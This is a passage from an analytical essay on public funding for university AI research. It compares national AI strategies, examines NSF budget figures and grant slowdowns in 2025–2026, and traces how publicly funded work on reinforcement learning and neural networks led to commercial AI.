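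Universities appear in Clifford's plan mainly as a source of skilled people and as users of computing. Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading* reports that Clifford recommended expanding the government's Turing AI Fellowships, which support leading AI researchers. Ministers pledged to fund more of them, along with AI degree courses and a new scholarship modelled on the Rhodes, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Rhodes Scholarships for AI’ backed under UK action plan* (2025). The fellowships do fund research, but the plan gave no cost for them.

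The government made much firmer promises on computing. It agreed to expand the country's public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and to start on a new supercomputing facility, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). It also extended the life of Archer2, an Edinburgh supercomputer that scientists in other fields rely on. In his foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) response, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, credited AI with pushing back the boundaries of discovery in universities, but this praise for AI's use in research does not commit the government to funding research on AI.

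On February 19, 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, published its own AI strategy, with £1.6 billion behind it for 2026 to 2030. If the period means four financial years, that is £400 million a year. A critic reading only the two earlier documents in early 2025 could have called the plan an unfunded mention of research, with a strong element of substitution, but the UKRI funding makes that judgment look hasty.

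AcademicJobs' *UK Government's Bold AI Bet*, an enthusiastic article on an academic recruitment site, lists six priorities for UKRI. The first is research to develop AI itself, including systems whose decisions people can explain and models that use less energy. The second is using AI to change how scientists in other fields work. The others are skills, commercial innovation, responsible AI and infrastructure. UKRI also plans more doctoral places and fellowships, so a decent amount of the money should go to people as well as machines.

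The share of the £1.6 billion that goes to research on AI is less clear. AcademicJobs gives the most detail about an allocation of up to £137 million for AI in science, in areas such as fusion energy, new materials and medicine. By 2030, its first goal is to use AI to get drugs ready for clinical trials within 100 days. Another £36 million is for upgrading a supercomputer at Cambridge. Both are worthwhile, but a researcher who studies learning algorithms would benefit only from the supercomputer.

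It is also unclear how much of the money is new. AcademicJobs calls the sum UKRI's largest single investment in AI, but gives no figure for UKRI's earlier AI spending. UKRI has a fixed overall budget, so some of the money may have come from other fields.

In June 2026, AI labs at Oxford and University College London received a smaller and more clearly targeted award of £60 million. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, presented it as a choice forced on a country that can't match large technology companies in cash and computing. The critics say governments don't make this sort of commitment. The award may be part of UKRI's £1.6 billion, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

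The Council for Science and Technology, the prime minister's senior scientific advisers, was still worried in October. It urged the government to draw up a plan for AI sovereignty, meaning enough domestic capability to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and warned that Britain could otherwise become "a high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). Supporters of university research can cite this warning, but so can people who want to build data centres or subsidise startups. It is evidence that Britain's advisers think the country is doing too little about AI, but weaker evidence that research is the part that needs the money.

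### The European Union and China

The European Union followed the same sequence as Britain, with a shorter gap. The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025, and the largest sums in it were for infrastructure. The Commission hoped to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. In October it published two strategies on the same day, one on getting industry to adopt AI and one on AI in science.

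The science strategy makes an unusually direct promise to researchers. The Commission said it would aim to double annual spending on AI in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, to more than €3 billion. But Horizon Europe's budget was already fixed until the end of 2027, so until then the extra money has to come largely out of other research. The Commission also set aside much more for computing than for people, with €600 million for scientists' access to computing and €58 million for networks to train and attract researchers.

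Many European AI researchers had wanted something more ambitious. Since 2018, a group of them has campaigned for a "CERN for AI", a large shared laboratory like the one European physicists have in Geneva. The Commission responded with RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing, data and talent, mainly to help scientists use AI in their own fields.

China is difficult to judge by its strategies. In July 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan that gave basic theory a prominent place and listed the topics on which the government wanted breakthroughs, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, but it did not include an overall budget. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines, issued in August 2025, are largely about adoption. They call for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Science is the first of the six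 areas in which the guidelines call for AI to be applied. They also call for more work on the theory of AI models, but do not give a sum for it.

Both Chinese documents, like the American plan, mention university research without committing money to it. But Chinese ministries, provinces and research funds treat a State Council plan as an instruction and find money for it afterwards, so the lack of a stated sum means much less in China than it would elsewhere. Classing a plan as an unfunded mention therefore proves little on its own. The lack of public complaint from Chinese researchers is also weak evidence, since they have less freedom to criticise the government.

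By early October 2026, seventeen countries had endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which covers access to data, computing and research integrity (Daws, 2026, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*). These conditions make research easier, and governments can agree on them without deciding who pays for the researchers. Together with Britain's £137 million, Europe's RAISE and America's Genesis Mission, the Kyoto Vision suggests that when governments do connect AI with science, they usually mean research that uses AI.

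### Australia and New Zealand

The complaint that AI strategies leave out university research funding fits smaller countries better. New Zealand published its first AI strategy in July 2025, later than any other OECD member. The government said the country should focus on adopting AI developed elsewhere rather than compete to develop the foundations. It offered guidance for businesses but no new money for university research on AI.

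New Zealand's choice is defensible for a country of about five million people. It can use a discovery from Toronto or Beijing as soon as someone publishes it, and it will contribute only a small share of the world's AI research however much it spends. The usual reply is that a country needs some researchers of its own to understand and adapt what others discover. The New Zealand government seems to have partly accepted this argument, because later in 2025 it set aside up to NZ$70 million over seven years for AI research, through a new institute for advanced technology. That is a modest sum, at most NZ$10 million a year on average, but anyone who judged the country's policy by its strategy alone would have got it wrong.

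Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, is more of a mixed case. The main new sum was A$29.9 million for an AI safety institute, and universities received no comparable new commitment. The government also pointed to more than A$460 million that it had already made available or committed to AI, including research grants. It described this funding as existing, but a reader who saw only the total could easily mistake it for new investment.

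### Where the first premise holds

| Strategy | New money for university research | Closest degree of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017 | C$125 million over five years, mainly for research on AI | None |
| Canada, June 2026 | Up to 70 more chairs; no published sum | Partial substitution |
| UK action plan, January 2025 | More fellowships; no published sum | Unfunded mention, partial substitution |
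| UKRI, February 2026 | Part of £1.6 billion; unclear how much is new | None, though partly for research using AI |
| EU, October 2025 | Aim of over €3 billion a year for AI, largely from an existing budget | None, though weighted towards AI in science |
| China, August 2025 | No sums for anything | Unfunded mention |
| Australia, December 2025 | Little; mostly existing grants | Unfunded mention |
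| New Zealand, July 2025 | None in the strategy; up to NZ$70 million later | Substitution |

The first premise does not hold for all leading strategies. It was plainly false of Canada in 2017, and it is false of Britain and the EU if their research funders' strategies count, as they should, because researchers apply for funding under them. The premise holds best for New Zealand and Australia, and for the headline plans that Britain and the United States published in 2025.

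Since about 2021, governments have put most of the new money in their AI strategies into computing, companies and adoption, and much of what they offer scientists is for using AI in other fields. Canada is the clearest example because it started from the opposite position. Critics would have a much stronger case if they made this narrower claim instead of suggesting that governments had forgotten about universities.

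## How much public money there is, and how to compare it

University researchers get most of their public money from ordinary budgets, so the critics' second premise, that public funding for university AI research is low or falling, matters more in practice than the first. It is also easier to get wrong, because a writer using only NSF's tables could accurately report that the agency's AI funding rose by half in 2025, that the White House proposed to raise it by 3%, or that the White House proposed to cut it by a third.

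### Choices that change the answer

In the United States, funding figures differ most by stage of the budget. For fiscal 2026, President Trump requested $3.9 billion for NSF and Congress provided $8.75 billion. NSF then obligated about $6.4 billion of its research money, meaning it made binding commitments to pay it out, mostly as grants.

Budget requests are a particularly poor guide to what researchers get. The historical tables in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) show that since fiscal 2020 presidents have requested between $3.9 billion and $11.4 billion a year, while Congress has provided between $8.4 billion and $9.9 billion. Congress gave NSF less than President Biden requested but more than President Trump wanted. In most years, the previous appropriation would have been a better forecast than the request.

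Funding totals also depend on how the field is defined. NSF counted $965 million of AI funding in its 2025 plan, but $1.96 billion for all networking and information technology, which includes cybersecurity, software and supercomputing. It warns that the AI figure overlaps with other topics, so adding it to the totals for quantum computing or manufacturing would count some grants twice. The AI figure also covers education, datasets and computing facilities, so it is larger than the amount researchers receive in grants.

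Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, puts universities' share of NSF's research and education money at about 80%. Widder has spent his career making the case for NSF, though most of his figures come from the agency's own plans. The share varies a lot within NSF. In 2025, the law reserved 41% of the budget of NSF's technology directorate (TIP) for small businesses, so moving money into TIP can reduce what universities receive without changing NSF's total.

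Whether NSF's budget has grown depends on the measure. Its appropriation rose 27%, from $6.9 billion in 2010 to $8.75 billion in 2026. Consumer prices rose by roughly half over that period, so the agency can buy less research than before. As a share of US GDP, its budget fell by about two fifths. Of these measures, the inflation-adjusted budget is the best guide to whether researchers have more or less to work with, while the share of GDP better reflects how much priority a country gives to research.

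Even a year-to-year comparison depends on what is counted. NSF's 2026 appropriation was 3% below 2025's if the 2025 figure includes the $234 million in equipment money that Trump cancelled, and less than 1% below if it doesn't.

### Whether NSF's AI funding rose or fell

| NSF | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $9,060m | $8,826m | $8,750m | $3,963m |
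| Computing directorate | $989m | $933m | – | $346m |
| AI, all directorates | $636m | $965m | $655m (requested) | $655m |
| All information technology | – | $1,962m | – | $821m |
| Awards made | 10,937 | 8,647 | 6,218 | – |

The award counts come from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants, as reported in the American Institute of Physics newsletter *THE WEEK OF OCT 5, 2026* (2026). Several cells for 2026 are empty because NSF had not published how it would divide that year's money when it sent Congress its 2027 request in April. The 2027 total excludes $900 million that the White House requested for an Antarctic research ship.

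The administration requested $655.23 million for AI two years in a row. That is 3% more than the 2024 figure of $635.65 million, given in NSF's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (AI)*, but 32% less than the 2025 plan of $965.18 million.

The two baselines differ by $330 million, and NSF does not explain why in its budget documents. NSF as a whole had less to spend in 2025 than in 2024, so the increase can't have been new money for the agency. The budget of the computing directorate, which managed more than half of the AI funding in 2024, shrank by 6%. NSF also made a fifth fewer awards in 2025. So NSF must have moved a lot of money from other fields into AI, started counting more of its existing work as AI, or done both.

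A change in counting seems to me the more likely explanation for most of it, though the evidence is circumstantial. The change need not have been dishonest. Many biologists and physicists have started using machine learning, and a programme officer could reasonably classify a project as AI in 2025 that would not have qualified two years earlier. One piece of evidence against this explanation is that NSF added a note saying it had merged two older categories into its advanced manufacturing total, but added no such note for AI.

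If NSF did widen its definition, the 32% cut may partly reflect that change. The 2027 request matches the previous year's to the nearest $10,000, so officials appear to have copied it forward, and they drew up the original before NSF had published any 2025 figure. The 32% figure would then compare a broad count of AI funding in 2025 with a narrow one for 2027. Critics who cite the 32% figure and officials who cite the 3% figure should at least mention this possibility.

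### Who would have received the AI money

NSF's breakdown of its 2026 request is more informative than either percentage because the same table gives the 2024 figures. The computing directorate's AI funding would have fallen 17%, from $342 million to $285 million. Other parts of NSF would have gained a total of $77 million, including increases from $20 million to $50 million for biology, from $2 million to $24 million for geosciences, and from $73 million to $90 million for mathematics and physical sciences.

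So although total AI funding rose 3%, funding for computer scientists working on AI fell substantially. The division between fields that develop AI and fields that use it isn't exact, since mathematicians also study why learning algorithms work and biologists sometimes invent new ones. But most of the growth was in fields that mainly use AI, which fits the pattern in the British, European and Canadian plans.

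The rest of computer science would have done far worse. Excluding AI, the computing directorate's budget would have fallen 90%, from about $647 million in 2024 to about $62 million in the 2026 request. That money pays for theory, security, networks, databases and any other computing research not labelled AI.

Some of the directorate's AI money would not have gone to research projects either. For 2027, NSF proposed to spend $96 million of the directorate's $346 million budget on research infrastructure. If NSF divided its AI total as it had the year before, the directorate's AI and infrastructure spending would add up to $381 million, more than its whole budget. At least $34 million would therefore have to count as both, presumably for computing facilities for AI researchers.

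NSF estimates that applicants would be much less likely to win a research grant under its 2027 request. In its 2025 plan, it expected to fund 5,800 of 32,200 research grant proposals, or 18%. Under the 2027 request, it would fund 2,100 of 31,100, or 7%. The average grant would rise from $192,000 a year to about $219,000. NSF also expected the number of graduate students it pays to fall from 40,200 to 13,000, and the number of postdoctoral researchers from 4,500 to 1,000.

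These rates cover all fields, and AI proposals would probably do better than average. But at a 7% success rate, reviewers would have to reject a lot of good work, and researchers would write about fourteen proposals for each one funded. People who apply at those odds tend to propose whatever they think is safe. Funding for basic and applied research would both have fallen by about 60% under NSF's classification, so the administration does not seem to have planned a shift away from basic research in particular.

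### Congress provided the money, but NSF held some back

Congress rejected that budget for 2026, so its effects are hypothetical. What NSF did with the money Congress provided is not.

NSF obligated $6.4 billion in research funds in fiscal 2026, down 23% from $8.3 billion the year before, according to AIP. The number of awards fell by 28%, to 6,218. Awards were already low in 2025. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, reported that NSF had made more than 10,000 awards by mid-September in each of the four years before 2025.

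The New York Times reported an unspent sum of $1.4 billion, while the White House budget office expected in August that NSF would carry $1.7 billion into 2027. The larger figure fits the accounts better, because Congress provided about $8.1 billion for research and education, and subtracting $6.4 billion leaves $1.7 billion.

Part of the delay came from a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 and the White House's delay in releasing NSF's budget, according to *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026). NSF also put new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale on hold in April, and had lifted the hold for all but Princeton by the end of May. Proposals from those universities and their collaborators had waited an average of 91 days for final processing, compared with ten days for others. The hold was alarming for the researchers affected, and possibly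 illegal in Harvard's case, but it explains little of the overall decline, because the four universities received 218 new grants in 2024 and NSF made about 2,400 fewer awards in 2026 than in 2025.

The bigger reason seems to be that NSF chose to keep the money. A spokesman told the New York Times that it had "carried over funds to invest in agency priorities" that matched the administration's initiatives. Nature had reported earlier that NSF was holding about $1 billion for Grand Research Challenges, a programme from the White House science office. The National Institutes of Health, under the same president, spent its entire budget of about $34 billion for outside researchers. Noam Ross of Grant Witness thinks the difference came from the restrictions Congress writes into each agency's spending law.

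A defender of NSF can say that the money isn't lost, because the agency has two years to spend its research appropriations and did not have to return any to the Treasury in September. NSF has also announced twelve funding calls worth more than $1.5 billion for foundational research, both basic and applied. If all the money eventually goes to good projects, the country will have lost little besides time.

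But a year's delay can do permanent damage to a laboratory. A professor without a grant in September can't admit a doctoral student to work on the project, and a postdoctoral researcher whose contract runs out will take another job, probably at a company if they work in AI. The delay also affects who chooses the research subjects. Michael Kratsios told Congress that the White House does not pick individual proposals, but it would still have a lot of influence over the research if NSF reserved $1 billion for a programme that the White House designed.

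No published count separates AI from other fields, but given the administration's priorities, I expect AI awards fell by less than 28%. For university research in general, the slowdown is the best evidence for the critics' second premise, because Congress had provided money that researchers did not receive. Appropriations alone would not show the slowdown, since they fell by only about 1%.

### How NSF divided what was left

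The division of the money also changed. Congress gave NSF's main research account the same amount in 2024 and 2026, $7,176.5 million, but Widder found that the six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%. Funding for social sciences fell by 40%, biology by 27%, geosciences by 22% and engineering by 17%. The TIP directorate, which NSF created in 2022 to turn research into products, gained 46%.

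Widder does not give figures for the other two older directorates, computing and mathematics. The average cut was 16% and the four he lists all lost more, so these two together must have lost less. He says all six fell more than 5% below their 2024 level, the limit Congress had set on cuts. That puts computing below about $940 million, a mild cut compared with biology's.

Only about a third of what the older directorates lost went to TIP. Most of the rest went to mission support, polar programmes and activities that cross several fields. NSF staff told *Science* that they suspected the agency was saving money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion TIP programme that offers teams $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts with milestones. An ambitious university AI group might do very well out of X-Labs, but the programme would be much less suitable for a professor with one graduate student and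 an unusual idea.

During the same period, in April 2026, President Trump dismissed the entire National Science Board, which removed most of the people at NSF who might have objected. Congress created the board in the 1950 Act to set NSF's policies together with the director and to advise the president and Congress on science. Until 2012 the Senate had to confirm its members. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder 2026) argues that ending Senate confirmation weakened the board and that this harmed NSF in 2026.

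The dismissal removed an independent body that could question the transfers to TIP, though nobody has shown that a sitting board would have stopped them. It can't have caused the slowdown, which began months earlier. NSF also has no permanent director. AIP's *THE WEEK OF NOV 23, 2026* (2026) reported that the Senate committee's chairman had cancelled a vote on the president's nominee, Jim O'Neill, and that the acting head would leave at the end of the year.

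### The 2027 budget in December 2026

Congress had not settled NSF's 2027 budget by early December, two months into the fiscal year. The White House had requested $3.96 billion, and House appropriators had backed $7 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft on November 12 that would provide about $8.8 billion, according to the committee's *COMMERCE, JUSTICE, SCIENCE, AND RELATED AGENCIES, 2027*. Ngun (2026), in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, puts the figure near $8.83 billion, about 1% above 2026. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, called the increase modest.

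Ngun, who works for an advocacy group called Stand Up for Science Foundation, reports that the senators' draft also criticises the administration for ignoring the limit on cuts to individual NSF directorates, objects to the dismissal of the agency's board and rejects a White House plan to close the social sciences directorate. The House left more to NSF's discretion. For a computer science department, the Senate's conditions could matter as much as its extra money, because the total appropriated for 2026 had little bearing on how the money was distributed.

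A temporary law was keeping NSF open at existing funding levels until December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another extension, to February or March, was most likely, and quoted a senator on the appropriations committee who had heard nobody talk of finishing the full-year bills. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that the Senate's Republican leader took a procedural step on December 3 towards combining an extension with the annual defence bill. The final decision will then probably fall to the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses. A cut as large as the White House requested looks very unlikely.

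Kovac (2026), in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*, reported that the temporary law also suspended the White House's proposal to give political appointees control over research grants. The suspension lasts only as long as the law does, and according to Ngun the Senate's full-year bills would not block the proposal. The wording of the next extension therefore matters to universities, as well as the amount of money it provides.

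### How much of the Genesis Mission could reach universities

The administration's best response is the Genesis Mission, to which federal agencies have pledged $5 billion. That is more than five times NSF's AI total for 2025, but the White House has not published how much of it will go to universities or over how many years it will be spent.

According to NSF's 2027 request, its part of the Genesis Mission would include automated experiments, methods for using AI in the laboratory, and very large datasets that AI systems can use. NSF also said that new investments in its AI Research Institutes would support the mission by concentrating on AI for science and on combining AI with quantum computing. Those institutes are part of NSF's $655 million AI request, so adding the Genesis money to that total would probably count some of it twice.

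If universities received 80% of the $5 billion, their usual share of NSF funding, they would get $4 billion, but this is surely too high. The Energy Department leads the programme and does much of its research in its own national laboratories. Universities run some of those laboratories under contract, as the University of California does at Berkeley, so money recorded as a payment to a university could fund nobody on campus. Universities would need about a third of the $5 billion just to match the research money that NSF left unspent in 2026. They might get that much, but hardly any of it would be for research on AI itself.

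### The rest of the federal government

NSF provides only part of the government's AI research money. In the last budgets of the Biden administration, civilian agencies reported a total of roughly $3 billion a year for AI research and development, including money for companies and government laboratories as well as universities. That total excludes the Defense Department, which spends much of its AI money on weapons and other systems rather than on research that universities could publish.

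Advocates often compare this with a much larger target. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it, recommended doubling civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. A bipartisan group of senators endorsed that figure in 2024. Actual spending has been closer to a tenth of it. The gap is large, but it is a shortfall against a recommendation that the commission reached by repeated doubling. The commission did not estimate what the last few billion dollars would achieve, or whether there were enough good researchers to spend them.

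### Comparing countries

International comparisons are even less reliable. The amounts below are for the largest public programmes with a usable annual figure, and the shares of GDP are based on rounded GDP figures.

| Funder | Amount a year | What it counts | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2025 plan | $965 million | AI in all fields, including education and computing | 0.003% |
| US civilian agencies, about 2024 | About $3 billion | AI research and development by any recipient | 0.01% |
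| UKRI, 2026–2030 | £400 million | AI research, skills and computing | 0.013% |
| Horizon Europe, target | €3 billion | AI in all fields, including grants to companies | 0.016% |
| Canada's research agencies, past decade | C$100 million | Research on AI and research that uses it | 0.004% |

The figures in this table cover different things, so they don't give a reliable ranking. The European figure is a target, and it excludes what Germany, France and other member states spend themselves. The Canadian figure is a ten-year average, so current spending is probably higher. The American figures exclude defence. Any of these differences could change the order. I would use the table only to judge scale. Each of these programmes costs less than 0.02% of GDP.

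Governments don't collect the data that would make these comparisons better. The OECD gathers figures on public research budgets by purpose, such as health, energy and defence, but it has no category for AI. Some of its researchers have tried to identify AI funding by searching the descriptions of individual grants for AI terms. This applies the same test to every country, but it also picks up projects that mention AI only in passing, and more applicants have reason to mention it now.

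The OECD has good figures for what universities spend on research in all subjects, whoever pays. In the early 2020s this was about 0.35% of GDP in the United States, 0.55% in Germany and nearly 0.7% in Canada. American universities look underfunded on this measure, yet most of the leading AI companies are American. Canada's universities spend about twice as much relative to GDP, but its AI industry is smaller. High spending on academic research doesn't guarantee a large AI industry, and a country can build one with lower spending, partly by hiring people trained in other countries.

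China is the hardest country to compare. Its universities spent only about 0.2% of GDP on research, because companies do most of the country's research and development. Basic research gets about 7% of Chinese research spending, compared with about 15% in the United States. Estimates of the government's AI spending are very uncertain. Using public records, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that China spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018, including defence. That estimate is now old, and probably no one knows whether China outspends the United States on academic AI research.

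### Why the gap with private spending proves little

Critics often compare public funding with company spending, which is far larger. The Technology Policy Institute's figure for company spending in 2025, more than $300 billion, is over 300 times NSF's AI total. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the narrower measure of private investment in AI companies, put the US total at $109 billion in 2024.

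Most of the $300 billion was for data centres, though, and companies use many of those to serve customers. A fairer comparison would include only what they spend on research, which they rarely publish. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and for training models. That is about five times NSF's AI total, far below the 300-to-one ratio. However, the estimate covers a single company, leaves out salaries, and must be far below what OpenAI spends now.

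Even a like-for-like ratio of public to company spending wouldn't show that governments spend too little. If companies doubled their research budgets next year, the ratio would halve even if public funding stayed the same. Governments spend very little on improving smartphones compared with the companies that sell them, and few people consider this a problem. Whether public funding is too low depends on two things the ratio doesn't measure: what an extra grant would produce, and whether a company would have done the work anyway.

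Private spending affects universities more directly by raising their costs. AI companies compete with them for researchers and chips, so a grant that keeps up with consumer prices can still buy less AI research each year. The median NSF research grant in the 2025 plan was $154,200 a year, which has to cover a student, part of a professor's salary and the university's overheads. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips has typically cost well over $200,000.

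## How university research reached commercial AI

Nobody can know in advance what an extra grant would produce, so supporters of university research usually point to what earlier grants produced. Their claim, the third premise, is that public research was a cause of today's commercial AI. This is loosely true of nearly every AI product, because companies read published papers and hire university-trained people. It is much less clear how much difference the public money made.

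### Four routes to a product

University research can reach a company in at least four ways:

- An idea or algorithm: researchers publish a method and a company uses it, usually without paying them.
- A dataset or tool: researchers release data or software that saves companies from building their own.
- Trained people: a company hires someone who learned the field on a public grant, often for work that the grant never covered.
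- A founding team: researchers start a company. Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, had NSF's support both as a graduate student and as the company's founder, according to NSF's *Impacts from Investments*.

How research reaches commercial use affects who benefits. Canadian ministers now care more about startups than papers because people and companies settle in particular places, while anyone in the world can use a published algorithm.

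Researchers usually name their funders in their papers, so it is easy to show that publicly funded work came before a product, but much harder to show that the product would not exist, or would have come later, without that work. Suppose a university team publishes a method in 2014 that a company would otherwise have found in 2016, and the method is worth $1 billion a year. The public money then produced $2 billion of benefit, which is an excellent return on a grant but far less than the method's total value.

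### Reinforcement learning: the Air Force tests an odd theory

Reinforcement learning is the best-documented case. It began with A. Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at an Air Force avionics laboratory in Ohio. He thought that living things try to maximize something like pleasure, and that each neuron does the same for itself. He rejected the common view that living things try to keep their bodies in balance.

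The Air Force paid the University of Massachusetts to examine this theory under a three-year contract that began in September 1977. Andrew Barto remembers the work as pure curiosity, but the sponsor had uses in mind. *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981), the final report on the contract, describes the aim as finding out whether goal-seeking components could help build machines that understand images, recognise speech and make decisions. Some of the money came from the laboratory where Klopf worked, and he appears to have overseen the contract. So the Air Force was paying to test an idea from one of its own scientists, which peer reviewers might well have turned down.

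Barto wrote in Communications of the ACM that he and two students, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson, could spend nearly all their time on Klopf's ideas and similar ones, with no pressure to publish. They dropped parts of Klopf's theory but kept its unusual way for a machine to learn.

Most learning programs of the time used examples that came with the right answers, but a reinforcement learning program gets only a score. Barto compares it to a filmmaker who knows what percentage of critics liked a film, but not what would have improved it. The filmmaker has to try different films and see how they do. The program must keep choosing between the action that has worked best so far and one that might turn out to be better. A simple rule is to repeat the best action so far most of the time and occasionally try another.

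In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Anderson showed that a program could learn in this way to balance a pole on a moving cart. It could push the cart left or right, and its only outside feedback was a failure signal when the pole tipped too far or the cart reached the end of its track. One part of the program chose the pushes, and another learned to predict failure, which gave the program feedback long before the pole fell.

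Sutton turned this kind of prediction into a general method, temporal-difference learning, in his 1984 doctoral thesis. It deals with a problem familiar to anyone who has lost a long game of chess: working out which of the many moves was the mistake. Instead of waiting for the result, the program compares each prediction with the next one. In its simplest form:

New estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

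Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, and a move later at 70%. There is no reward yet, because the game isn't over. With a step size of 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position from 50% to 52%. Over many games, wins and losses change its estimates for the last positions first, then for earlier ones, back to the opening.

The public paid for most of this early work. Anderson's (1986) thesis, which combined reinforcement learning with multi-layer neural networks, lists three successive Air Force contracts and no other sponsor. Barto considers the thesis the ancestor of modern deep reinforcement learning. But Sutton moved to GTE Laboratories, the research arm of a telephone company, where he published the best-known account of temporal-difference learning in 1988. A conference paper by Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) had both corporate and public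 support, since GTE employed Sutton while NSF and the Air Force supported Barto.

### From a pole on a cart to ChatGPT

For years, few people cited the Massachusetts group's papers. Barto and his colleagues kept training doctoral students and spent much of their time connecting their work to established mathematics, partly to interest experts in other fields. Barto and Sutton also spent about five years on a textbook, published in 1998.

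Games brought the method more attention. At IBM in the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro used temporal-difference learning to train a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best humans. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, who led that project, had written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning in Go under Sutton at the University of Alberta. DeepMind therefore had access to the method through a researcher trained by one of its inventors, as well as through textbooks.

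OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to make language models more helpful. People compared answers to the same question, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. It then trained the language model to write answers that the second model scored highly. ChatGPT and other leading chatbots used this technique, as NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* notes. Since 2024, AI companies have also relied heavily on rewarding models for correct solutions to mathematical and programming problems.

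OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 45 years after the Air Force contract began. AlphaGo's victory came after 39 years. Some companies used reinforcement learning earlier in less visible products, so 45 years is the delay to mass use, not to the first sale. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit that arrives after 45 years has to be about nine times the cost to break even. Reinforcement learning surely meets that threshold, given how little a postdoctoral researcher and a few students cost, but plenty of good research would not.

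Michael Littman, an NSF division director and reinforcement learning researcher, probably overstated the case when he said in NSF's announcement of the award that many AI breakthroughs "wouldn't be possible" without Barto's work. In 1948, Alan Turing had proposed a machine that learned from pleasure and pain, and in the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that improved by playing itself. Paul Werbos, who later managed NSF grants, described a method related to temporal-difference learning in 1977. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found a way to train chatbots on human preferences without reinforcement learning, though they derived it from the reinforcement learning version.

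Most researchers had dropped reinforcement learning by the 1970s, and companies showed little sign of taking it up again. The Massachusetts group did more than anyone else to revive it. Air Force funding very likely sped up its development by years, though nobody can say how many.

### Neural networks and ImageNet

Neural networks are large sets of simple mathematical functions whose settings a computer adjusts as it sees examples. They had more supporters than reinforcement learning, but Geoffrey Hinton still struggled to find a university where he could study them. He worked at four institutions between 1976 and 1986, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with many layers. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, calculating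 for each connection whether strengthening it would improve the answer. Others had already found the basic idea. The US Navy's research office and a private foundation paid for the 1986 work.

Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 with support from CIFAR, an institute funded by Canadian governments and private donors that later ran Canada's first AI strategy. Yann LeCun, who spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, went to Bell Labs, the laboratory of the telephone company AT&T, in 1988. Companies used his neural networks, which at one point read more than 10% of all the checks deposited in the United States. The networks did much worse on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on. From 2004, CIFAR paid for a small programme, directed by Hinton, for researchers who still believed in neural networks.

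Fei-Fei Li supplied the labelled images that neural networks lacked, although she wasn't thinking about the networks. At Princeton in 2007 she started ImageNet, which grew to 14 million labelled images in nearly 22,000 categories. Her team first calculated that labelling the images with the help of undergraduates would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years. Li wrote in her memoir that her laboratory spent those years "on the knife-edge of our finances".

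NSF deserves some of the credit for ImageNet, mostly for grants other than the one it names. Its *Decoding the Visual World* credits an NSF early-career award with supporting Fei-Fei Li when she launched the dataset in 2009. But her team presented it that June, and the award began in July, for a project on interpreting events in images, according to her CV, Li (2011). Her own research money at the launch came from Microsoft and Google. An NSF grant did support her co-author Kai Li, who also had money from four technology companies. NSF had also paid for part of Fei-Fei Li's graduate training, and its 2009 award probably helped her expand the dataset and run the annual competition that made it famous.

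Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the competition in 2012 with AlexNet. Its design was close to LeCun's from the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable settings, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. Its top five guesses included the right label for 85% of the images, 10 percentage points more than the previous winner's. Within months, Google paid $44 million for the company the three had formed. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

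Public money mattered at several points, but AlexNet also depended on a network design from a company laboratory, labels from Amazon's workers and two Nvidia graphics cards. Toronto's competitors included a publicly funded Swiss laboratory, which had trained similar networks on graphics cards and won image-recognition contests with them in 2011. Several companies had also started using neural networks for speech. Without Hinton's entry, the boom would probably have started a year or two later.

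### Attention, the transformer and FlashAttention

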